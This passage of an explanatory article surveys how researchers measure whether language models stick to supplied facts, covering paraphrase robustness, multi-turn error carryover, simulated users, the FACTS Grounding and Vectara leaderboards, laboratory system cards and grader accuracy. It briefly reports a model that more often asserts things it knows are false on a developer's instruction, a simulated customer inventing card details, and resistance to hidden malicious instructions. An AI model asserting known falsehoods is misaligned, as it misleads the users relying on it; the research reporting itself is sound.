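The gap is partly due to reliability starting closer to a perfect score. Between the agents ranked last and first on the tracker, accuracy rises from 16.7% to 74.6% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Accuracy therefore covers 70% of the distance to a perfect score and reliability 58%, a much smaller difference. The robustness scores were also near their ceiling to begin with.

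Consistency is also harder to separate from accuracy than the framework implies. The last-ranked agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the other 14 agents, probably because it fails most tasks every time. An agent that improves from very low to middling accuracy will usually become less consistent. This could help explain the researchers' finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones.

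Agents generally coped well with broken tools, but on the tracker their robustness to reworded instructions ranges from 0.76 to 0.96. The result on rewording is the most useful one for anyone writing a fact sheet.

Only the τ-bench half of this work tests adherence to supplied facts. It uses just 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. An agent that never failed on those 26 could still fail on about one in nine similar tasks.

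### Rewording the question

The robustness ratio compares two averages, so it can hide many changes in individual answers. If rewording makes ten answers wrong and ten others right, the ratio is still 1. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Question, Different Answers* that such cancelling out is common.

The researchers took questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks and had GPT-4.1 mini paraphrase them. Automatic checks removed paraphrases that were too close to the original wording or didn't ask for the same information. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs of questions agreed that 92% to 98%, depending on the benchmark, asked exactly the same thing. The 13 models answered with randomness switched off so that any differences would come mainly from the wording.

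Average accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points, but the *mismatch rate* was often several times larger. The mismatch rate is the share of questions for which the result on the original wording differs from the most common result across all wordings.

| Model and benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Mismatch rate | Questions with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.0 | 23.1% | 39.2% |
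| Qwen3 0.6B, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | −4.7 | 23.3% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA (obscure facts) | −3.4 | 19.1% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | +0.1 | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K (school word problems) | −0.4 | 3.1% | 15.1% |

The change in accuracy here is the accuracy of the most common result minus that of the original wording.

The rates above 23% come from very small models, and GPT-4.1 never exceeded 14%. The factual benchmarks count declining to answer as a separate result, so a mismatch doesn't have to involve a correct answer. Qwen3 1.7B had a mismatch rate of 21.8% on SimpleQA, where it answered about 1% of questions correctly, so it was mostly switching between wrong answers and no answer. This still matters for adherence, because a chatbot that declines to answer one wording of a question but invents an answer to another is not reliable.

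Paraphrases that change a question's meaning can distort the share of questions with mixed results more than the mismatch rate. If one paraphrase in twenty changed the meaning, and each question had five paraphrases, about 23% of questions would have at least one bad paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues repeated the check with several stricter judges and reached the same conclusions, so bad paraphrases are unlikely to explain most of the effect.

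They also compare the worst case, where a model must answer every wording correctly, with the best case, where one correct answer is enough. For some models, the best-case score was about 30 percentage points above the ordinary score. They take this as a sign that a model often has the knowledge but can't reliably retrieve it. Some of the gap must be luck, however, because each extra wording gives the model another chance to guess correctly.

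As a remedy, they suggest having the model paraphrase the question before answering. This raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models on SimpleQA, but mostly because the models attempted more questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. A clinic that wants its chatbot to abstain when the sheet doesn't contain the answer should be wary of this method.

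An earlier measure looks at how close a model is to changing its answer. Two models can both say that the village of Cunter is in Switzerland, one with 95% probability and the other with 40%, and the second is easier to tip over. In *Assessing Factual Reliability of Large Language Model Knowledge* (Wang, Haddow and colleagues, 2024), the MONITOR score starts from the probability that a model gives to the correct answer when the prompt begins with that answer. It then records how far the probability moves, on average, when the researchers remove the hint and reword the question (*D*₁), and when they put a misleading word such as "England" in front instead (*D*₂). Leaving aside the averaging over facts, the score is:

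MONITOR = √((*D*₁² + *D*₂² + *D*₁*D*₂) / 3) / *p*

Here *p* is the starting probability. If *p* is 0.9, *D*₁ is 0.2 and *D*₂ is 0.4, the score is 0.34. Lower scores are better. The 12 models, with 0.56 to 30 billion parameters, scored between 0.48 and 0.75. Models with better scores tended to have higher average accuracy across the prompts (a correlation of −0.85). The method needs access to a model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

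### From learned knowledge to supplied facts

Neither Faghih and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues gave the models a fact set to follow. The factual questions in both studies test what the models learned in training, so the studies' rates don't predict how often a chatbot with a fact sheet will change its answer.

The true rate is probably lower, because a model that can read the answer in its prompt doesn't need to recall it. The mathematics results offer some support for this. Word problems contain all the numbers needed to solve them, and GPT-4.1's mismatch rate on them was less than a quarter of its rate on obscure facts. But it also answered 94% of the word problems correctly, compared with 38% of the obscure questions, and answers that are nearly all correct have less room to change.

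The clinic can use the same methods. It could keep its sheet fixed and ask for the same fact in several ways, such as "What does a flu shot cost at 70?" and "I'm 70, do I have to pay for a flu shot?" It could also keep the question fixed and reorder or reword the sheet, to see whether a harmless edit changes the answers. The scores to report are the share of facts that the chatbot gets right in every version and its mean accuracy across versions.

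MONITOR's misleading words need more care, because a good model should ignore an irrelevant word such as "England" placed before a question but should accept a sentence on the clinic's sheet.

### Errors that carry into later turns

In a conversation, a chatbot may build on its own earlier mistakes, a risk that doesn't arise when questions are asked separately. Suppose it wrongly tells a 70-year-old patient that a flu shot costs $30, and the patient then asks for the total for two people, both 70. The sheet is still in the prompt, but so is the wrong answer, and the chatbot may reply "$60".

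In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in three-turn conversations. They wrote 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and had another model write the two follow-up questions as each conversation developed. Outside programming, the tested models had to cite a source for each factual claim. A grader then searched for the source, read it, and failed the claim if the citation was wrong or the source didn't fully support it.

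Averaged over the four subjects, web search reduced the failure rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60% to 30% and that of GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 54% to 38%. Search mostly fixed the references, but the models still often made claims that the cited sources didn't support. On the research questions, Opus 4.5 with search got the reference wrong in 7% of claims, while the source failed to support the content in 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 the figures were 6% and 52%. The researchers note that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, so they may often have described papers they had not read in full.

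In law, research and medicine, the failure rate rose over the three turns. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes, and counted how many false references from the first turn of the research conversations reappeared later. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166 (20%), while Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%).

Errors do carry over in those results, but the effect seems too small to explain the whole rise. Follow-up questions also tend to ask for finer detail, which is harder to get right at any point in a conversation. In programming, the failure rate fell over the conversation, and the researchers attribute this to follow-ups that narrowed the task to something like fixing one function. The difficulty of the later questions therefore matters at least as much as the length of the conversation. Replacing a model's first answer with a correct one and asking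 the same follow-ups would isolate the effect of the error.

*HalluHard* doesn't give models a set of facts to follow. Without search they rely on learned knowledge, and with it they choose their own sources. Its check on whether a cited source supports a claim can also be used with a supplied document, and is close to the "according to *P*" standard of Rashkin and colleagues. The grader agreed with people on 88% of these judgments in a sample of about 120 claims.

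### Models that play customers and patients

A simulated customer is a better test of long-term adherence than intended. The model playing the customer receives a file describing the customer's identity and goals, and must stick to it for many turns while another model asks unplanned questions.

*Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) splits each simulated customer's file into separate statements and checks whether the simulator keeps to each one through conversations of up to ten exchanges. The statements include facts about the customer, such as living in New York, and rules of behavior, such as revealing little about oneself. A statement fails if the simulator breaks it even once, so the test measures the worst case over turns. A fact that never comes up counts as kept.

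The table gives the percentage of statements that each model kept. The harder set contains 150 files that the researchers wrote for this test.

| Model | Facts: airline | Facts: shop | Facts: harder set | Rules: airline | Rules: shop | Rules: harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.4 | 91.7 | 72.0 | 65.6 | 46.1 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89.3 | 88.6 | 72.0 | 59.6 | 40.8 | 31.0 |
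| Gemma 3 27B | 98.7 | 91.0 | 80.1 | 59.0 | 39.5 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.9 | 84.8 | 73.6 | 41.0 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.3 | 82.0 | 54.7 | 49.2 | 40.8 | 18.0 |

The models kept to facts much better than to rules of behavior. Failure rates averaged over every kind of statement, including the tasks the customer wanted done, ranged from roughly 10% to 40%. A model did the tracking, and its results matched people's on 92% of the facts but only 73% of the rules, so the scores for rules are less certain.

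The researchers also read about 50 conversations and sorted the failures. A third involved forgetting or confusing parts of the file, and 23% were contradictions. In one, the file said the customer didn't have their credit card details to hand, but the model made some up when the agent asked for them.

Reminding the model of its file and its progress before each reply raised the average score by up to 5.4 points, and training raised it by up to 14.1. On the harder set, training made Llama 3.1 8B better at completing the customer's tasks and raised its overall score from 72.9% to 80.0%, but the share of facts it kept from the customer's file fell from 73.6% to 59.0%.

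Other studies report error rates that look incompatible until one checks the unit. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to τ-bench, pairs of annotators found simulated-customer errors in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of shop conversations and 16% of those in a new telephone-company setting. Most did no harm, but 13% of the airline conversations and 12% of the shop ones had an error that made the agent's task impossible. (For the telephone company, the paper gives this figure as 6% in one place and zero in another.)

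By contrast, *AppWorld-UL* (2026) and *COMPASS* (2025) report error rates per reply. *AppWorld-UL* reports 4 wrong replies out of 312, or 1.3%, and *COMPASS* found that 4% of 198 replies revealed the customer's requirements incorrectly. At 1.3% per reply, about 12% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one error if errors were independent. The newer figure is still an improvement, but not the thirtyfold one that a direct comparison suggests.

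Omissions are also common among simulated-user errors. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025) describes a benchmark of questions about hospital databases. The benchmark detects simulated-user errors and reruns the affected conversations. In 41.8% of these errors, the simulated user never mentioned a condition from its instructions, and in another 19.5% it ended the conversation before giving all the information.

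These mistakes distort the agents' scores. If the simulated customer forgets to mention the pet bed, the agent fails through no fault of its own, and its pass^k falls. Simulated customers can also make an agent's pass^k higher than it would be with real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulators were more uniform and cooperative than the people, gave more information at the start, and objected less when things went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the customer was the main source of failure in 62% of the failed conversations with real people, often through ambiguity or misunderstanding.

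Medical schools have a similar use for patients simulated by language models, because hiring actors to train students is expensive. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) lists invented details and inconsistent character among the known problems with these simulations. *MentalHospital* (2026) measures these problems in simulated psychiatric patients by comparing their replies with the health record. Its coverage and precision scores correspond roughly to recall and precision on a list of facts. It also separately counts unsupported symptoms, histories and explanations.

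Clinicians' ratings can catch problems that a claim-by-claim check misses. *DischargeBench* (2026) had two emergency physicians talk to 48 simulated patients and rate, among other things, whether each one fit its assigned medical scenario and recalled as much as its file specified. In *A Voice-Enabled Virtual Patient System for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* (2025), a pilot study, experienced clinicians interviewed simulated patients and scored their symptoms. Their scores closely matched the assigned profiles but were slightly too severe. One clinician found a patient factually consistent but sometimes inconsistent in behavior.

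A simulated patient also can't decline to answer as a clinic's chatbot can. If a student asks about siblings and the file doesn't mention any, saying so would ruin the exercise, so the model has to invent something harmless and stay consistent with it. But an invented symptom could change the diagnosis. A sensible rule would treat the file as complete for symptoms and medical history, let the model invent everyday details, and add each invented detail to the fact set for the rest of the conversation.

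## Public leaderboards and laboratories' own tests

A clinic that needs a model for its chatbot is unlikely to run experiments like these itself. It will probably look at a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by their score on a fixed test, or at the results a laboratory publishes with a new model. Two well-known leaderboards measure how closely models follow supplied documents. Google runs one, called FACTS Grounding, and Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from documents, runs the other.

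### How FACTS Grounding produces a score

FACTS Grounding has 1,719 prompts. Google has published 860 of them, and Kaggle, a data science platform that Google owns, keeps the other 859 private so that developers can't train models on them. Each prompt contains a document, a user's request, and an instruction to use only that document. In one prompt, the document is a study of pregnancy in women aged 40 and over, and the user asks for a summary of three kinds of complications. The documents come from the web and average about 2,500 tokens, and the longest have 32,000.

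People wrote the requests, which cover fields such as finance, retail, medicine and law. Jacovi and colleagues removed any that called for creative writing, expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning. They also wanted only requests that the document could answer, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model abstains when a fact is missing. The benchmark doesn't use counterfactual facts either. A model may have seen some of these web pages in training, and a claim it recalls from memory passes if the document supports it.

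In the original version, three models graded every response: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two of them labeled each sentence as supported, contradictory, unsupported or not in need of support. A sentence such as "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no support.

A single contradictory or unsupported claim makes the whole response fail, as it does under the standard of Rashkin and colleagues.

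To catch evasive answers, the same three models also judged whether each response addressed the request. A response failed this check only if all three judged it evasive. This lenient rule lowered the tested models' final scores by only 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points, so most omissions went unpenalized.

Each grader scores a model by the share of its responses that the grader passes, and the published score is the average of the three graders' scores. A response that two of the three graders pass therefore counts as two-thirds of a pass.

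When the leaderboard opened, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6%, and OpenAI's o1-preview came last of nine models with 61.7%. Scores could depend almost as much on the grader as on the model. On the public prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 69% of o1-preview's responses, while GPT-4o passed 50% of them. The graders also rated their own outputs about 3% higher on average than those of other models. Jacovi and colleagues used graders from three companies to limit this bias.

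### Same prompts, new graders

In December 2025, Google released version 2 as part of a larger set of tests, which Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. Version 2 uses the same prompts as version 1, but the graders are now Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with slightly different instructions.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that model family, gives version 1 scores from Kaggle's leaderboard for five of the same models. The table shows both sets of scores as percentages. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

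| Model | Version 2 | Version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 ± 2.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 ± 2.1 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 ± 2.1 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 ± 2.1 | – |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 ± 3.3 | – |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with reasoning | 61.8 ± 2.3 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 ± 2.3 | – |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.1 ± 2.3 | 79.1 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 54.8 ± 2.4 | – |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 ± 2.3 | – |
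| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 ± 2.3 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 ± 2.3 | – |
| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1 ± 2.3 | – |
| o3 | 36.2 ± 2.2 | 69.9 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 ± 3.0 | 62.1 |

The new graders seem to be about twice as likely to fail a response, whichever model wrote it. Between the two versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate rose from 12.2% to 25.8% and o3's from 30.1% to 63.8%. The rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet also slightly more than doubled, and o4-mini's rose by a factor of 1.9. The five models stayed in the same order. The drop in score was larger for o3 (33.7 points) than for Gemini 2.5 Pro (13.6 points) because o3 already had a higher failure rate.

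Some of the change may have other causes. The version 1 scores for o3 and o4-mini come from their high reasoning settings, and Cheng and colleagues don't give the settings used for version 2. The new pair of graders may also disqualify more responses as evasive. But no plausible change in settings would double the failure rates of models from three companies at once. A stricter grader isn't necessarily more accurate, since it can also fail responses that people would accept.

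The shift makes comparisons across versions misleading. GPT-4o scored 78.8% on version 1 when the leaderboard opened, but the much newer Gemini 2.5 Pro leads the December 2025 table with 74.2%. From these scores alone, a reader would conclude that the best models had become worse at following documents.

Within version 2, newer models do not always score higher. Gemini 3 Pro scored five points below its predecessor, a larger gap than the confidence intervals can account for, though its score is too close to GPT-5's to rank the two. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5, a gap so large that a difference in reasoning settings seems a likely cause.

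The wider margins of error for Claude 4.5 Opus and o4-mini are about what a test of 860 prompts would give, so Kaggle may have scored these two models on only half the set. This could have affected the result for Opus, because at launch the two Claude models in the test averaged five and seven points higher on the public half than on the private half, for no obvious reason.

More recent scores are scarce. According to the newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (The Aggregate Digest, 2026), GPT-5.2 led FACTS Grounding in March 2026 with 76.17%. OpenAI has released several models since then, including GPT-6 Astra, but none seems to have a published FACTS Grounding score.

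News reports often quote the *FACTS Score*, which averages FACTS Grounding with three other tests. These cover obscure facts from memory, questions that require web search, and questions about images. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was fourth on FACTS Grounding but had the highest FACTS Score, 68.8%, because it did so well on memory and search. For a clinic that wants a chatbot to follow a fact sheet, the relevant score is FACTS Grounding, not the average.

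### Google's models on Google's benchmark

Google designed the benchmark, owns the platform that runs it, supplies one of the two graders, and makes three of the top four models in the December table. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), the announcement of the new tests, highlights that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro in search and 35% fewer in answers from memory. The results table shows that the newer model did worse on grounding, but the text doesn't mention this.

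None of this is evidence that the scores are rigged. GPT-5, the other grader, comes from a competitor, and a GPT model led the ranking in March 2026. Self-preference could still help Google and OpenAI a little, because version 2 no longer has a grader from Anthropic. If each grader still favors its own company's models by about three points, averaging the two graders' scores would reduce that advantage to one or two points, much smaller than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 12-point lead over Claude 4.5 Opus.

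Outsiders can check some of this by running a model on the 860 public prompts and having a different grader score the responses.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Since 2023, Vectara has run a leaderboard that measures how often models' summaries of articles contain something the article doesn't support. The first version used 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, according to SourcePulse's *hallucination-leaderboard by vectara*. Over time, the best models' scores became so close that the ranking was of little use.

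Vectara replaced the test in late 2025. The new one has 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens on subjects such as law, medicine, finance, sports and technology. About half are fairly simple, such as a first-person news article about panic attacks, and the rest are more complex, such as a chip manual that explains which pins determine how a device starts up. The larger number of articles makes the results more precise. If a model's true hallucination rate is 10%, chance could shift the measured rate by about 1.9 percentage points either way with 1,000 articles, but only by about 0.7 with 7,731.

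The prompt tells the model to use only the passage, not to infer anything, and to keep the summary to 20% of the passage's length. If the model can't summarize the text, it should reply with a set sentence. A detection model called HHEM, which Vectara also developed, then gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The two main results are:

- answer rate = articles summarized / articles supplied
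- hallucination rate = summaries with a score below 0.5 / articles summarized

The hallucination rate excludes refusals, so a model can lower it by declining difficult articles. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 100 of 1,000 articles, a rate of 10%. If it declines 50 of those 100, its hallucination rate falls to 50/950, or 5.3%. Its answer rate is still 95%, just enough to qualify for Vectara's chart of the 25 best models. A real model wouldn't pick out its own failures so precisely, but the example shows why the hallucination rate and answer rate should be considered together.

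Hallucination rates were much higher on the new test than on the old one. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%, and models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM had rates not much higher. Models known for their reasoning did worse. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Every model did worse on complex articles than on simple ones, and longer articles generally led to more hallucinations.

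Vectara doesn't explain why reasoning models do badly. The reason may be that they draw more conclusions from the text, which the prompt forbids even when the conclusions are valid. HHEM may or may not penalize such sentences.

Among models that reason before answering, o1-preview, o3 and o4-mini did badly on FACTS Grounding, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are near the top. These results don't fit a simple rule that reasoning hurts adherence.

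Omissions don't affect Vectara's hallucination rate. A summary a fifth as long as its source has to leave something out, but a model that picks the least useful facts scores as well as one that picks the most useful. Vectara also publishes the average length of each model's summaries, which helps identify models that keep their rate low by writing very little.

The figures above date from the relaunch. DEV.co, a software site, lists May 2026 as the leaderboard's latest update, so the ranking has probably changed.

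Vectara has a commercial interest in the leaderboard showing high hallucination rates. Its announcement ends by recommending two of its products to customers who need to reduce hallucinations: HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinated text. Outsiders can't reproduce the ranking, because the articles are private and the commercial version of HHEM behind the scores differs from the one anyone can download. But the company has been open about some of the weaknesses. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara's researchers cite the limits of existing detectors as their reason for building a second leaderboard with a different grader.

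### What laboratories report about their own models

When a laboratory releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card* or similar technical report describing how it tested the model. These documents report a lot about hallucination, but much of it concerns factuality.

Google tests its own models on FACTS Grounding, which measures adherence to supplied documents, and includes the results in its Gemini 2.5 report. On version 1 of the benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8%. For competing models, the report mostly uses figures published by their developers, but the FACTS scores for every model come from Kaggle, which makes this comparison fairer than many in the same table.

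*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists *factual hallucinations* and *input hallucinations* as separate failures. An input hallucination is presumably an error about the material a model has received, such as describing the contents of a file it was never given. This category overlaps with adherence but is probably narrower, since a model can read a real document and still get one detail wrong.

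Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two configurations of one model, released in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them reports that the model hallucinates inputs less often than earlier Claude models. The finding comes from an automated audit in which other models put it through many simulated situations and rate its behavior. The card's summary gives no rate, so a clinic can't tell from it how often the model would misreport a fact sheet.

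Mythos 5.1 made no such progress on factual questions asked without source material. It abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones. Its net score was about the same.

The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 more often follows a developer's instructions to assert things it knows to be false, if it judges that the falsehoods would do little harm. Anthropic counts this as less honest under pressure. FaithEval, by contrast, rewards a model for giving the answer that a false passage supports. Telling a user something false is different from reporting what a document says, but a chatbot that answers from a fact sheet in its instructions can easily be doing both. If the model knew that a price on the clinic's sheet was out of date, quoting it could look dishonest.

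OpenAI has published detailed hallucination rates, but they measure factuality. According to the news site Aigazine's summary of the GPT-5.2 system card, the rates come from thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. A grader with web access checked the responses, so a response that contradicted a document in the prompt could still pass.

With reasoning on, 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The figures were 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5, and 1.5% and 8.8% for GPT-5.1. Each model's error rate is six or seven times as high per response as per claim.

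OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven safety findings on subjects such as cybersecurity, jailbreaks and monitoring, but none on whether the model sticks to the documents it is given. The card does report on a related skill, ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads. On OpenAI's internal test, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. A clinic whose chatbot reads web pages needs this protection, but a model that resists every attack may still misstate a price.

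The card also warns readers not to compare its safety scores with those in earlier cards, because OpenAI keeps changing its policies, graders and datasets. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on a set of health questions because it had set up the test incorrectly.

### Why the percentages can't be compared

Gemini 3 Pro failed 31% of the time on FACTS Grounding and 13.6% on Vectara's test. In both tests, the model is told to use only the supplied document, and a whole response fails if it contains an unsupported claim, but the tests differ in almost every other way.

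| | FACTS Grounding, version 2 | Vectara's current test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer a request about a document | Summarize an article in a fifth of its length or less |
| Number of items | 1,719 | 7,731 |
| Length of source | About 2,500 tokens on average, up to 32,000 | Up to 32,000 tokens |
| Unit scored | Whole response | Whole summary |
| Grader | Average of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 | HHEM |
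| Omissions | Fail only if the response doesn't address the request | Ignored |
| Refusals | Should fail, since they don't address the request | Left out of the hallucination rate |
| Runs per item | Apparently one | Apparently one |
| Published number | Share that pass | Share that fail |

Response length probably explains part of the gap, because FACTS Grounding asks for long responses and Vectara's limit keeps summaries short, especially for short articles. The two tests have the same maximum source length, but that doesn't make them equally difficult, because the typical document may be much shorter than the longest.

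FACTS Grounding and Vectara's test treat refusals differently. A model that declines a tenth of the items would lose up to ten points on FACTS Grounding, while its hallucination rate on Vectara's test would stay the same or improve. The tests also use different graders, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap between a model's two scores comes from the model. Changing the graders alone doubled the failure rates on FACTS Grounding.

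Rankings, like percentages, don't carry over well from one leaderboard to another. GPT-5 is among the top three models on FACTS Grounding, yet its hallucination rate on Vectara's test is more than three times that of the leader. For a chatbot that answers patients' questions, FACTS Grounding is the closer match, because it uses varied requests and includes a check meant to catch useless answers. Vectara's test is more relevant to someone who wants short summaries of long reports.

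Neither leaderboard measures reliability, which requires several responses to the same prompt. The margins of error on FACTS Grounding are about the size that one response per prompt would give, and Vectara describes a single summary per article. A clinic can use a leaderboard to narrow the choice to two or three models, but it then has to run repeated tests with its own fact sheet.

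## How accurate the graders are

Changing graders roughly doubled the measured failure rates on FACTS Grounding and more than tripled the penalty for counterfactual facts in the study of false database entries. The scores alone can't show which grader was more accurate, so testers compare each grader's verdicts with those of people who have read the same responses.

### Three kinds of grader

Human graders read the source and the response and mark any claim that the source doesn't support. Testers use these verdicts as the reference, but human grading is slow and expensive, and graders sometimes disagree.

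An *entailment classifier* is a model trained only to estimate whether one text follows from another. HHEM, the detector behind Vectara's leaderboard, does much the same job. The version anyone can download has just 110 million parameters, so it can grade thousands of responses with little compute.

A *prompted model* is a general-purpose model, such as GPT-5, that receives the source, the response and written grading instructions. It can apply detailed rules about what counts as support, but small changes to the instructions can change its verdicts a lot.

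### The FACTS graders compared with people

Cheng and colleagues tested possible graders for version 2 of FACTS Grounding on 320 responses that people had labeled. The percentages they report imply the following counts, where "grounded" means the response adhered to its document.

| Grader | Grounded responses passed (of 252) | Ungrounded responses passed (of 68) | Share of all 320 passed |
|---|---|---|---|
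| People | 252 | 0 | 79% |
| GPT-5 | 183 | 22 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 | 35 | 77% |

*Sensitivity* is the share of grounded responses that a grader passes, and *specificity* is the share of ungrounded responses that it fails. Papers that treat a hallucination as the thing to detect swap the two terms. GPT-5's sensitivity was 73% and its specificity 68%, while Flash's were 83% and 49%. Flash's overall pass rate is close to people's only because the 35 ungrounded responses it passed nearly offset the 42 grounded ones it failed.

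Accuracy alone is a poor measure of these graders. A grader that passed every response would agree with people 79% of the time, more often than GPT-5 (72%) or Flash (76%). The most accurate grader in the comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro with the version 1 prompt, reached 81% but caught only 10 of the 68 ungrounded responses.

Cheng and colleagues therefore chose their graders by *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the "grounded" and "ungrounded" labels, which counts the rarer label as much as the common one. GPT-5's F1 was 0.80 for grounded responses and 0.50 for ungrounded ones, giving a macro-F1 of 0.65. The 0.50 is low because GPT-5 labeled 115 responses ungrounded and people agreed on only 46 of them.

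Macro-F1 still depends on the mix of good and bad responses in the validation set. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) instead recommends the average of sensitivity and specificity, called balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on the mix. It is 50% for a grader that guesses at random or passes every response. Among the FACTS graders, Flash has a slightly higher macro-F1 than GPT-5, but GPT-5 has a higher balanced accuracy, 70% to Flash's 66%.

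The same table helps explain why scores fell between the two versions of the leaderboard. With the version 1 prompt, the three original graders failed 14% of these responses on average. The two new graders, with the new prompt, failed 30%. People failed 21%, so the old graders were too lenient and the new ones are too strict. Much of the difference comes from the new prompt, which Cheng and colleagues describe as only slightly modified. Switching to it cut the share of responses that GPT-5 passed as a grader from 88% to 64%.

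The graders in version 1 were also sensitive to the wording of their prompts. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts with each grader, and GPT-4o wrongly passed between 18% and 98% of ungrounded responses, depending on the prompt.

### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

If a tester knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity, the true pass rate can be worked out from the observed one. A grader passes most of the grounded responses and some of the ungrounded ones:

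observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the standard correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders.

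Suppose a model gets an observed pass rate of 70%. With the error rates calculated from the FACTS table, the corrected rates are:

- GPT-5 as grader: (0.70 + 0.676 − 1) / (0.726 + 0.676 − 1) = 0.94
- Gemini 2.5 Flash as grader: (0.70 + 0.485 − 1) / (0.833 + 0.485 − 1) = 0.58

The same 70% could therefore mean that the model nearly always follows its documents or that it fails to do so two times in five. Cheng and colleagues don't publish corrected scores, and there are good reasons not to take these two numbers literally.

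The specificities were estimated from only 68 responses. Lee and colleagues give a formula for a 95% confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the grader's error rates and the test. For a test of 1,719 responses, as on FACTS Grounding, the interval runs from about 80% to 100% with GPT-5 and from 39% to 77% with Flash. Most of that width comes from the small validation set, so adding test prompts would hardly narrow the interval.

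The other reason is that a grader's error rates can vary with the model it is grading. If the rates in the table held for every model, the two graders' average score would be about 42% for a model that never gave a grounded response and 78% for one that always did. But o3 scored 36% on the leaderboard and o4-mini scored 29%, so the correction would make both scores negative. The leaderboard's check for evasive answers lowers scores a little, and the 42% could be off by about ten points because it is based on so few ungrounded responses. This could explain o3's score, but probably not o4-mini's. Perhaps o4-mini's failed responses each contained several errors, which would make them easier to catch.

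*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same grader error rates can make the comparison between them much worse. On a set of biology exam questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large, acting as the grader, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Mistral could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did better with Qwen's. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened the false gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. These were exam answers, not responses to a document, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

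Grader errors also matter more as models improve. Suppose the clinic's chatbot gives 1,000 responses, of which 20 contradict or go beyond the sheet. A grader that catches 90% of bad responses and passes 95% of good ones, which is far better than either FACTS grader, would catch 18 of the 20 bad responses but also fail 49 good ones. The chatbot's measured failure rate would be 6.7%, when the true rate is 2%.

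### FaithBench

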